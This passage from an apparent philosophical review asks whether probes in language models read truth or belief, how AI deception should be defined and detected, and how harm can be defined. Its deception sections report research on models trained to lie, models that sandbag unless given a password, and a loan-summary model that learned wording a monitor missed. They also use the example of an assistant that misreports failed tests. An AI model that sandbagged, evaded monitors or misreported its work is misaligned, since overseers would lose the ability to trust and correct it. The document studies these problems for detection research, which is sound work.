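Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, approached the question from the other side. In Gemma 2 2B, they traced which internal features raised the score of a truthfulness probe and which raised the probability of the next word. They then switched these features off:

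| Features switched off | Probe score (41.9 before) | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|
| Those behind the probe score only | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next word only | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 2.9 | 67% |

Most of the probe score thus depended on features that also help to produce text. For toxicity, by contrast, removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score cut that score by 60 per cent and never changed the next word. These results are mildly encouraging for truth, but the model is small, and changing the next word is very different from changing a recommendation about umbrellas.

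### True, believed or true in context

So far, a state that tracked the network's beliefs would have passed almost every test that a truth-tracking state passed. To tell the three properties apart, we need sentences that have some of them but not others.

| Sentence | True | Believed | True in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | yes | yes | yes |
| "The Sun goes round the Earth", from a model told to play an ancient astronomer | no | no | yes |
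| The wrong date for a battle, from a model whose training books all gave that date | no | yes | yes |

Marks and Tegmark used only sentences like the first one. The fictional statements that Ying and colleagues used, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", come closer to separating the properties. Read literally, no statement of this kind about Frodo is true, because he never existed, but probes trained on ordinary facts still sorted the fictional statements well. One can reply that everyone reads such sentences as if they began with "In the story", which would make this one true. The ethical examples are harder to explain this way. The label on "I told the jury the correct information" records that this is good conduct, not that anybody did it. A direction that sorts both ethical and factual statements may track something broader than truth, such as acceptability.

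In the set with the dishonest prompt, the labels follow what the user expects. The user has asked for falsehoods, so true statements count as lies. A probe that tracked truth whatever the context would rank these statements backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked the user's expectations would score near 1. The probes trained on ordinary statements scored close to 0.55, which fits neither. The probe trained on everything did well here, so under this prompt it gave false statements the higher scores. Its direction therefore tracks something other than truth alone, which seems closer to what counts as honest in the situation.

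The set of answers changed to please a user provides some evidence about belief, because its labels depend on whether the model abandoned its first answer, whether or not that answer was right. Probes trained on facts and other ordinary statements scored 0.74 on this set before the model's chat training and 0.62 after. So these probes track the model's beliefs rather weakly when a user is pressing for a different answer, and chat training appears to make this worse.

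von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran the most direct test of belief against context. They had three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answer questions both as ordinary assistants and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Each character got about 100 questions on which it would disagree with the facts, which gave 8,916 answers in all.

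A probe could do well on these by recognising the instruction to play a character. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed the assistant's true answer under the character's instructions, so that both answers had the same context. Many of the eight earlier probes they tried then failed to give the true answers higher scores. Three further tests looked for the reason by setting truth against some other property:

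- Likelihood. Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes the more probable one.
- A character's belief. The prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, but not that she will say so.
- Compliance. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions. It passed all three tests and separated truths from falsehoods best overall. Its training data prepared it for the compliance test in particular, so passing that test is less impressive than passing the others, but it still suggests that these models contain a state that survives role-play.

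The test can't show whether this state follows truth or belief. Von Klinski and colleagues defined a model's default belief as the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and they checked this by sampling five answers to each question. They then discarded every question the assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, default belief and truth always agree, so the test includes no case like the misdated battle, where the state would have to follow belief because the network would have no information about the right date.

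The new probe may also fail to track belief under other kinds of pressure. Cooney trained 13 models to say the opposite of beliefs revealed in their written reasoning, and every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

### Objections to the four standards

Friedman and Duede argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that a state could meet all four standards without being a belief. Their example is *acceptance*, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. A defence lawyer may accept at work that her client is innocent, draw consistent conclusions from this and base every decision on it, then tell her husband at home that the client is obviously guilty. Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by how each changes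 with circumstances. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that we need to study behaviour across many settings instead.

Herrmann and Levinstein would say that we have to examine a language model's internal states, because its behaviour is limited and we can't reward it for honest answers with money, as economists do with people. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because models now carry out long tasks. Researchers could also combine the two approaches by reading a state while they raise the stakes and keep the evidence fixed, and then while they change the evidence and keep the stakes fixed. Schouten and colleagues (2025) have done part of this, and found that adding a premise to the prompt can change a truth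 probe's output for the sentence that follows. A belief should change in this way if the premise is evidence. The effects of role-play look more like acceptance. I think the objection shows that a further test is needed, but the other four are still necessary.

A different worry is that language models may not represent propositions, which are the things people believe. "Snow is white" and its French translation express the same proposition, but probes read activations for particular sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein concede in a footnote that most of the research has been about sentences, and they would like more work on how models themselves represent possibilities. If a model only had states tied to particular strings of words, it would be misleading to call one of them a belief.

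The best reply is that coherence already tests for this. A state that gave the same mark to every wording of a claim about where the cup and the dog are, in any language, would function as an attitude to a proposition, whatever its format. The objection then depends on how well models pass tests of rewording, and the fragility that Haller and colleagues found supports the objection.

Finally, coherence may be the wrong requirement. Probability theory requires certainty about every logical truth, and nobody has that. A person who knows which country each of five cities is in may miscount how many are in Germany, but she still has beliefs about all five. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so we should expect the same kind of failure. It has also learned from authors who contradict each other, and it may be consistent while playing one character but inconsistent between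 characters.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask only that a state be coherent enough, as people are, but this leaves open which failures matter. It seems sensible to be strict about negation and rewording, since a state that fails there doesn't represent what the sentence means. Failures of counting and long arithmetic should count against it much less. This weighting is a choice, but our reason for it doesn't depend on which candidate we prefer.

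### How well the candidates do

| Standard | What it is for | Verdict on the best-studied states |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | belief, adjusted to what we can check | Good on settled facts, in large models. Rivals pass too. |
| Coherence | belief | Good on negation from the middle layers onwards. Doubtful on rewording, poor on counting and longer arithmetic. |
| Uniformity | the interpreter | Good across kinds of statement. Poor when instructions or users push towards falsehood, unless the probe trains on such cases. |
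| Use | belief | Some influence on answers to direct questions. Almost no evidence about wider behaviour. |

Given these grades, I would not call any of the directions "truth" without qualification. The state that von Klinski and colleagues' new probe reads has the best claim to a more modest label, something like "what the assistant says when nothing pushes it to say otherwise". Before calling that state a belief, I would want to know whether the model uses it for anything besides answering questions, and I would want to see the probe's scores on questions the model reliably gets wrong.

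## Deception: a concept defined through belief and intention

If an AI assistant tells its user that a program passed every test when two tests failed, the message alone doesn't show whether the assistant deceived her, because it may have misread the results. It deceived her only if it didn't believe its own report and intended her to believe it. Anyone who looks for deception inside a network therefore has to look for belief and intention too, and any uncertainty about those carries over to deception.

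On the standard view in philosophy, as Williams and colleagues describe it, to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. The deceiver must not hold that belief too, or a teacher who passes on an honest mistake would be deceiving the class. If A deceives B about a claim p, the core principles are then:

- Intention: A acts in order to make B believe p.
- Disbelief: A does not believe p.
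- Falsity: p is false.
- Success: B comes to believe p.

Only intention and disbelief concern A's internal states. James Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), discusses an example from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. A prisoner, Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. He believes Gris is somewhere else, but Gris happens to be in the cemetery, where the soldiers arrest him. Ibbieta tried to deceive them and failed only because what he said was true. His mental state would have been the same if Gris had been elsewhere, so a detector that reads internal states should respond to him just as it would to a successful deceiver.

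A definition from psychology suits this purpose better. According to *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), psychologists define deception as an act intended to foster in another person a belief that the deceiver considers false. The definition doesn't require the belief to be false or the attempt to succeed.

### Definitions that leave out intention or belief

Lying is a different concept, because one can deceive without lying. On the traditional definition, to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him last night.

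Some philosophers, including Thomas Carson, think that one can also lie without intending to deceive. A witness at a violent criminal's trial, for example, might give false testimony to avoid being killed, without wanting anyone in court to believe it. Carson still holds that deceiving someone requires an intention to deceive.

If we remove the intention, however, the definition covers too much. Actors and novelists make statements they believe to be false, so they would count as liars. Carson avoids this by requiring the speaker to *warrant* the statement, in effect promising that it is true, as a witness under oath does and an actor on stage doesn't. He also requires the statement to be false, so on his definition Ibbieta didn't lie.

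Definitions made for AI vary in the same way. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines lying as outputting false statements despite "knowing" the truth in a demonstrable sense, even when someone instructs the model to produce misinformation. This definition keeps something like disbelief but drops intention and adds no warrant condition. Read strictly, it also counts writing a short story as lying.

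Peter Park and colleagues go further in *AI Deception* (2023) and define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They say this doesn't require AI systems to literally have beliefs or goals. A chatbot that regularly flatters its users into false opinions therefore counts as deceptive if its training rewarded flattery, whatever its internal states are. This definition is sensible for many purposes, since the users are misinformed either way. But Williams and colleagues point out that people who hope to detect deception from a model's internals need a richer definition that takes its internal states into account.

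In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues keep both belief and intention as conditions but define them through behaviour, using diagrams of how agents' decisions affect one another. Roughly, an agent believes p if it acts as it would after observing that p is true, and would act differently after observing that p is false. It intends an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, some other action would have served it just as well. For example, if the assistant would have no reason to give its report to a user who was never going to check, then it intends the report to stop the user from checking.

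Smith and colleagues cite both papers for their definition of strategic deception, but they require an attempt to cause a false belief. This makes their definition closer to Ward's, because a system can cause a false belief without trying to.

Philosophers also dispute whether deception requires causing a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as an open question whether preventing someone from acquiring a true belief is enough. An assistant that deleted the log of failed tests and said nothing about them would be a test case. According to *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, Ellin counts withholding information as deception if it misleads someone into a false conclusion. He also allows deception to be inadvertent, so the teacher whose clumsy example leaves the class with the wrong idea would count as deceiving them.

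### Five hard cases

The definitions classify ordinary fraud the same way but differ on the cases below. Here, "known falsehood" means saying something one believes to be false, for any reason, and "misleading effect" means regularly causing false beliefs, regardless of the speaker's state of mind.

| Case | Deceiving | Lying (traditional) | Known falsehood | Misleading effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
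| A model gives a wrong date that all its training books gave | no | no | no | yes |
| Mary's answer about Valentino | yes | no | no | yes, if she does this often |
| A poker player raises on a weak hand | yes | no | no | yes, if opponents often fold |
| A model told to play a guard denies a security breach | unclear | unclear | unclear | no, if the user knows it is a game |
| A novelist writes a con artist's lies | no | no | yes, read strictly | no |

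Mary's answer is a problem for any method that checks statements one at a time. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a lie detector as a method that classifies whether a given statement is a lie for the model in question. A perfect lie detector would not flag anything Mary said. It would also not flag the double bluff in an old joke, where a traveller truthfully says he is going to Pinsk because he expects his companion to conclude that he is going to Minsk.

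A poker player who bluffs doesn't state anything, but he bets because he expects his opponent to infer that he has a strong hand. It is less clear whether a poker program deceives its opponents. If it raises on a fixed share of its weak hands because doing so won games in training, its opponents will fold as often as they would against the human player, but the program may not represent their beliefs.

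Smith and colleagues discuss role-play at length because researchers often use it to produce examples of deception. One of their examples is a prompt from MASK, a set of honesty tests that the developer xAI uses in its risk management framework. The model plays a secret service agent who knows about an incident at a facility full of classified documents, and the President asks whether everything is secure. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro this prompt, it answered that the facility was "100% secure", but it also described its own posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but if the model believed it was writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction, it was not misleading anyone.

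Other evidence supports the fictional reading. Larger and newer Google models mostly judged MASK prompts implausible as prompts for a deployed system. Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered "AI safety researcher" when asked what job whoever wrote such a prompt probably had. It almost always dropped the character when Smith and colleagues told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these questions may have raised doubts that the model didn't have while it was answering the original prompts.

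Another of their prompts had a different result. It told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and under normal circumstances they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" is a sincere error, even though the same model would deny it in another conversation. The guard's false answer and the false claim to be Qwen both contradict what the model says elsewhere, but quite possibly neither is deceptive.

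With the novelist, a direction that responds to the lies may track the topic of deception and not the state of deceiving.

### Locating three things at once

To apply these principles to a network, we would have to find its states for deception, belief and intention together, much as we solve simultaneous equations. Smith and colleagues explain why this is harder for language models than for animals. If we know any two of what an agent believes, what it wants and what it does, we can often work out the third. A dog that stares at an unattended sandwich presumably wants to eat it, so its behaviour tells us something about what it believes. We can see a language model's outputs, but we are unsure both what it believes and what, if anything, it wants.

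Deception is also harder to identify in a chatbot because its actions are mostly statements. The best evidence that a person is deceiving us is often an action that doesn't fit what they say. If a chatbot contradicts itself across conversations, it isn't obvious which statement gives its real belief. Agents that edit files or spend money provide more evidence.

Uncertainty about each part adds to uncertainty about the whole. Suppose a researcher is 80 per cent sure that the assistant knew about the failed tests, and 70 per cent sure that, if it knew, it was trying to mislead the user. She should then be only 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent sure that it was deceiving the user. Even the best candidates for a belief state are doubtful when a model is under pressure, and no candidate for intention has been studied as closely.

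A reflex can look like an intention. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it behaves differently when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it doesn't, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs.

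Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that another group trained to summarise loan applications. Its reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. This language could come from a plan to conceal information from the monitor, or from a habit of writing harshly about certain people that involves no representation of the monitor. Smith and colleagues expect that it is a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say it would take further experiments to find out.

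Even if we found belief and intention in a system, it might have no additional state to label "deception". A chess program can make many discovered attacks, a standard tactic, without containing anything that stands for them, because each one may result from its search for good moves. A system might similarly deceive people whenever its plans required it, through whatever states it uses for planning. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* treats this relation between intentional descriptions and a model's internal algorithms as something researchers have to understand first. If deception works this way, the right way to detect it would be to read off what the system believes and what it is trying to make its listener believe, and compare the two. This would satisfy the core principles without requiring a direction that represents deception.

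### Finding examples to test on

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need examples they can label as deceptive or honest. They can sometimes get people to produce such examples. One group paid workers to write reviews of imagined hotel stays, so the researchers knew the writers had never been there. A language model given the same instruction may only be writing fiction rather than deceiving anyone.

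Hopkins and colleagues instead asked models a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. They then had another model, GPT-5, review these possible lies, giving it the correct answers and other background information. The review changed about 25 per cent of the labels overall, and 46 per cent in cases where a model seemed to favour its own earlier answers. Many apparent cases of agreeing with the user turned out to be random variation in the answers.

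Under the rubric for these reviews, the judge is not supposed to infer intent. An answer counts as a lie if it conflicts with the evidence or the known facts, or if it denies an ability the model clearly has, although honest mistakes don't count. But the rubric also lists "deliberately" leaving out important information and mixing truth with falsehood "to mislead". A judge can hardly apply those descriptions without inferring intent, so it seems difficult to exclude intention even when researchers try.

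*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a stricter rubric. The judge must first consider ten innocent explanations, including ordinary error, open fiction, harmless omission and a deception that the model considered but rejected. It must also identify whether any problematic content came from the model, its instructions or somebody else's text. True statements can be deceptive if the model deliberately selected them to create a false impression. The judge flags an answer only if the evidence clearly favours deception over an innocent explanation.

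The two rubrics would probably give different results for a case from Smith and colleagues. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help him build a weapon, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. The letter alone looks like a lie about what the model knows, but the explanation makes the response look more like an awkward refusal, since a deceiver wouldn't admit to the deception.

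A model fine-tuned to say false things isn't necessarily lying either. Cooney gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. It is lying only if it still believes otherwise, but it might now believe that the sky is green, or it might produce the words as a reflex. He surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found only limited evidence that the models believed something other than what they said.

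For his own tests, Cooney trained models that reason in writing before they answer. One of them acts on the belief that its user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that she is female and uses the feminine form of the verb. When asked directly whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does but should deny it, and then denies it. This is close to catching someone doing something that contradicts what they say. On new tasks where gender mattered only implicitly, the better version of these models acted on the belief 78 per cent of the time.

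Cooney acknowledges that the method only lets researchers test detectors on lies they already have some way of detecting, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself detecting a lie. These lies may be easier to detect than the ones researchers most want to catch.

### What the detectors respond to

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It was trained on the contrast between instructions to be honest and instructions to deceive. According to Cooney's account of the method, the factual statements that follow these instructions are cut off five words before the end, usually before it is clear whether they are true. The probe therefore can't have learned just to separate true sentences from false ones.

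Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. When Cooney repeated the work, he found that the released code had set the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled across many answers, instead of each answer's average score as the method described. With that corrected, the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent.

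Cooney then compared this type of probe with two other detectors. One reads the model's activation at its yes-or-no answer to the question "did you lie in the last message?" Its training data include models that lie and confess as well as models that lie and deny it, so it can't rely on detecting the word "yes". The other, from *How to Catch an AI Liar*, looks for a pattern in the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after a suspected lie. Cooney measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. All figures are medians, and ranking scores are in brackets.

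| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.75) |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.75) |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 (0.93) | 0.50 (0.62) |

Cooney had set each threshold so that only 1 per cent of ordinary chat answers would raise an alarm. If the false alarm rate stayed at 1 per cent, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that the probe caught about one trained-in lie in twenty. Its ranking score is much better, so part of the problem is that the threshold doesn't transfer to these lies. But anyone monitoring a real system would need examples of these lies to reset the threshold.

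The first column is about instructed lying, so these results show at most that the detectors track instructed lying. Some of the prompts set up role-play or apply pressure, so Cooney warns that a model may sincerely adopt the false belief in some cases. Across 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors he tested did better on more capable models.

The fourth detector is a language model that reads the written reasoning, and it scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. Cooney chose those lies because the reasoning revealed them, so the comparison favours this detector. It responds to *stated* intent. Smith and colleagues note that researchers can't use labels from written reasoning to tell a detector of deception from a detector of deception that the model has put into words.

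Cooney tested why the other detectors did badly by putting the instructions about the user's gender back into a prompt instead of training them in. The "did you lie?" probe then did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had disrupted it. The other two still did poorly, so they seem to miss this style of concealment however it arises. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues had found something similar with *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of prompted and trained-in lies. Cooney reports that both types of detector were close to chance in many of its settings. The benchmark labels a statement as a lie if the model knows it is false, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone, and it counts the model as knowing this if it holds the contrary belief in any context. Some of its "lies" may therefore resemble Gemini's claim to be Qwen.

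*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports similarly mixed results from an exercise in which one team trained models to *sandbag*, or underperform on tests unless given a password, and another team tried to identify them. The second team used a deception probe much like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The probe gave clearly raised scores for a sandbagging model called Cedar, and these fell when the team supplied the password. For another sandbagging model, Oak, the scores were no higher without the password than with it.

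Cooney quotes a remark from the same research that these models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If so, neither model intended to deceive, so the probe did not detect deception in Cedar or miss it in Oak, and its success with Cedar needs a different explanation.

Detectors trained on a wider range of lies aren't clearly better at finding the concept of deception. Hopkins and colleagues found that training their fine-tuned detectors on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play, but training on denials of one ability, reading pictures made of text characters, did transfer to denials of another, playing chess. This fits their suspicion that the detectors had learned surface form. EleutherAI, a research group that ran a lie-detection contest, noted that the lies in its tests were often factual claims that a judge could check without understanding anyone's goals or intentions.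 A detector of falsehood could therefore have done well.

| Detector | What the evidence best supports |
|---|---|
| Probe for honest and deceptive prompts | instructed lying, perhaps partly the topic of deception |
| "Did you lie?" probe | having just lied, mainly on instruction |
| Unrelated questions | after-effects of instructed lying |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | stated intent to lie |
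| Fine-tuned detectors of Hopkins and colleagues | the form of particular kinds of lie |

### Whether a useful detector must match the concept

Someone who runs an AI system might not care whether a detector responds to deception itself. A smoke alarm is useful even though it detects smoke rather than fire. Cooney uses the term *weak hope* for the similar view that lie detectors may help auditors even if they respond only to something that tends to accompany lying, such as misbehaviour in general. Smith and colleagues say it may be far easier to specify particular behaviours to catch in current models, such as altering tests so that a program passes, than to detect strategic deception.

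This is a good reply, but its strength depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose one answer in a thousand is deceptive, and a detector catches 73 per cent of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. In 100,000 answers it will catch 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag 999 honest ones, so only about one alarm in fifteen is correct. That may be fine if someone can easily check each flagged answer, for instance by rerunning the tests, but it would be a poor basis for withdrawing a model.

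The substitute also has to keep accompanying deception in new situations. Interrogators can sometimes detect lies because liars are often under stress, but this fails when the liar is relaxed. Joshi and colleagues accept that researchers may use measurable substitutes, but argue that they should specify when success with one should generalise. Researchers using a probe trained on instructed lies would have to explain why a system that deceives without instructions should be in the same internal state. The drop to 0.52 is evidence that such a system is often in a different state.

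Which concept a detector tracks matters most when its score is low. People can investigate an alarm, so a false one does limited harm. But Cooney's *strong hope* is that a detector could support claims such as "there is less than a 5 per cent chance that this model believes it has a certain hidden goal". A low score supports such a claim only if the detector would have responded to a lie about that goal, whatever led the model to tell it. A detector of instructed dishonesty could correctly give a score of zero to a model that was deceiving its developers without being instructed to.

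## Harm: a concept whose principles are disputed

Philosophers argue about the details of deception, but they agree that it has to do with misleading people. Disagreement about harm goes deeper. Most people would accept these three principles, yet it is surprisingly hard to find anything that satisfies all of them:

- Loss: harm leaves someone worse off.
- Reason: there is some reason not to cause harm, and to avoid suffering it.
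- Failing to benefit: someone who merely doesn't make another person better off has not harmed them.

The philosopher Ben Bradley proposed some conditions that a theory of harm should meet, and Rabenberg (2015) lists and mostly accepts them in *Harm*. For example, a theory should fit the clear cases, explain what all harms have in common, and not assume a particular view of what makes a life go well. It also shouldn't presuppose that harming is wrong, since harming an attacker in self-defence can be permissible.

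### Worse off than what?

On the *counterfactual account*, an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. A thief who takes a woman's bicycle harms her because she would otherwise still have it.

Cases of *pre-emption* are the first problem for the counterfactual account. In an example from Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (2022), Al breaks Tim's nose, but if Al hadn't been there, a second attacker would have broken it instead. Tim would have been no better off without Al's punch, so the account implies that Al did not harm him, which hardly anyone would accept.

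The account also conflicts with the principle about failing to benefit. In one of Bradley's examples, Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Hanna (2015), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, defends the account against both objections, but other philosophers have tried a different comparison.

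The *temporal account* compares a person with how she was before. This gives the right answer about Tim, whose nose used to be intact, and about Robin, who has lost nothing. But it fails for a child born with a painful condition, who has never been better off. Another difficult case, from Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, is a boy recovering from a long illness whose mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up no worse off than he was just before taking it, but she has plainly harmed him.

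Unruh thinks that in cases like the boy's, the question of whether someone is in a harmed state is confused with the question of whether somebody harmed them. The boy is in a harmed state because he is worse off than before he fell ill, and the temporal account was never meant to determine whether his mother harmed him. Unruh accepts that this distinction doesn't help with the child born in pain.

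On the *non-comparative account*, to suffer harm is to be badly off. That covers the child, but not a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug and loses a few points, since she is still very intelligent. Rabenberg objects that someone can be badly off without having been harmed. He imagines using magic to replace someone's lost arm. The new arm hurts whenever its owner raises it, so it is in a bad state, but he has not harmed the owner by providing it.

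| Case | Counterfactual | Temporal | Non-comparative | Usual judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al breaks Tim's nose before a second attacker can | no harm | harm | harm | harm |
| Batman keeps the golf clubs | harm | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| A child is born with an unavoidable painful condition | no harm | no harm | harm | harm |
| A professor loses a few IQ points to a drug | harm | harm | no harm | harm |

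Unruh combines the last two accounts. People suffer harm if their lives contain things that are bad for them, or if they have less of what is good for them than before. This matches the usual judgement in all four cases. Unruh argues that the two conditions form a single theory, because in both situations something has adversely affected the person's actual welfare. The account doesn't specify when one person harms another, which is what most rules against harm are about.

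### Bradley's proposal to give up the concept

In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), Bradley concluded from the failure of the main accounts of harm that the concept itself is defective. He called it a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wrote that it should "go the way of phlogiston". In Ramsey–Lewis terms, he claims that nothing satisfies the role of harm well enough to be its referent. He accepts that we have reasons not to break people's noses, but thinks we should state them using better-behaved concepts, for instance by saying that Al caused Tim pain.

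The counterexamples show that none of the three main accounts fits perfectly, but Lewis required only a good enough fit. They are also a poor measure of fit, because philosophers chose them to cause trouble. All three accounts agree about ordinary cases, such as a mugging or a poisoned well. The fit was much worse for "phlogiston", which refers to nothing. It seems more reasonable to say that "harm" refers partially to several properties, as Field said of the Newtonians' "mass". "Muggings harm people" is then true on every reading, while "Batman harmed Robin" is true on some and false on others. This concedes part of Bradley's case against the concept, because a concept that is indeterminate in the disputed cases can't settle them.

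Johansson and Risberg think there is a single good analysis of harm, that to harm someone is to adversely affect her well-being. They point out that a stock market crash can adversely affect the economy even if some other event would otherwise have done as much damage. In the same way, Al's punch can adversely affect Tim although a second attacker was waiting. Bradley suggested that people are more likely to call an act harmful if they think it is wrong. Johansson and Risberg reply that, if so, some of the judgements that count against existing theories are unreliable, and the theories may be better than they look.

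Analysing harm as an adverse effect on well-being comes close to restating it. Anyone unsure whether Batman harmed Robin will be equally unsure whether he adversely affected Robin's well-being. Johansson and Risberg see this as a strength, because an analysis of an unclear concept should be unclear in the same places, but they concede that theirs is less informative than its rivals. That is a drawback for anyone who wants to test candidate analyses inside a network, since "adversely affects well-being" is no easier to test for than "harms".

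### Harm in causal models

Engineers who want a machine to avoid harm need a definition it can calculate with. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the counterfactual account and compare an action with a *default action*, such as giving a patient no treatment. If U measures how well things go for the person, the harm is the average value of:

max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action))

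The "max" stops people who do better than they would have under the default from cancelling out the harm to people who do worse.

In their example, a disease kills half of the patients who receive no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both have the same survival rate:

Treatment 1: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

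Treatment 2: 0.8

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is the chance that a patient dies after the treatment but would have lived without it. Treatment 1 kills nobody, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20 per cent of patients, half of whom would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. But Treatment 2 also saves more patients who would otherwise have died, 40 per cent of all patients compared with 30 per cent for Treatment 1, so the survival rates are equal. A doctor who considers only survival rates has no reason to prefer either treatment, but one who gives extra weight to causing harm will choose Treatment 1.

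This formula gives the wrong answer about Al if his default action is to do nothing, because Tim's nose breaks either way and the harm is 0. Richens and colleagues have a more general version for such cases, which follows particular causal paths. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead change what it takes to cause an outcome. On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

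1. The outcome is worse for the person than a certain *default utility*.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

When we test for causation, we may hold fixed some facts about what actually happened, such as the fact that the second attacker never hit Tim. If we hold that fixed and remove Al's punch, Tim's nose stays intact, so the punch caused the break. If the default is an intact nose, Al harmed Tim.

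The default utility also deals with failing to benefit. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is to have none, and keeping them from him leaves him no worse off than that. But if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received a new set every season, the default plausibly includes the clubs, and Batman harms him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues similarly say that not tipping a waiter is a harm in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

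A default utility and a default action also give different results when things go wrong by accident. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives no harm, because the doctor took that action. Beckers and colleagues, who use a default utility, can say that the doctor harmed the patient without doing anything wrong.

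The verdict can also depend on which alternatives we include. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, because a stationary car is blocking the road. If the only alternative was a worse crash, the manufacturer can argue that the car harmed Bob but was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him, and he would have avoided both the fence and the stationary car. Beckers and colleagues show that the two sides use different lists of options, but don't try to settle the dispute.

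These definitions handle pre-emption well, but they leave the evaluative part of "worse off" to whoever chooses the utilities and the default. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing them. They suggest that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may be disagreeing about the right default. What a patient or a waiter is entitled to expect is partly a moral question, so whoever sets these numbers still has to rely on the disputed principles.

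### Whether two moralities can share one concept

One could also try to define the evaluative words, as Frank Jackson does in *From Metaphysics to Ethics*. His *moral functionalism* applies the Ramsey–Lewis method to the whole of everyday morality at once. Some of the commonplaces of everyday morality connect moral words with plain descriptions, for example that it is wrong to break someone's nose for fun. Others connect moral words with each other, or moral judgements with action. Jackson relies on the commonplaces people would accept after a great deal of critical discussion, not the ones they accept today. On his view, a moral word refers to whatever property fills its place in that improved morality.

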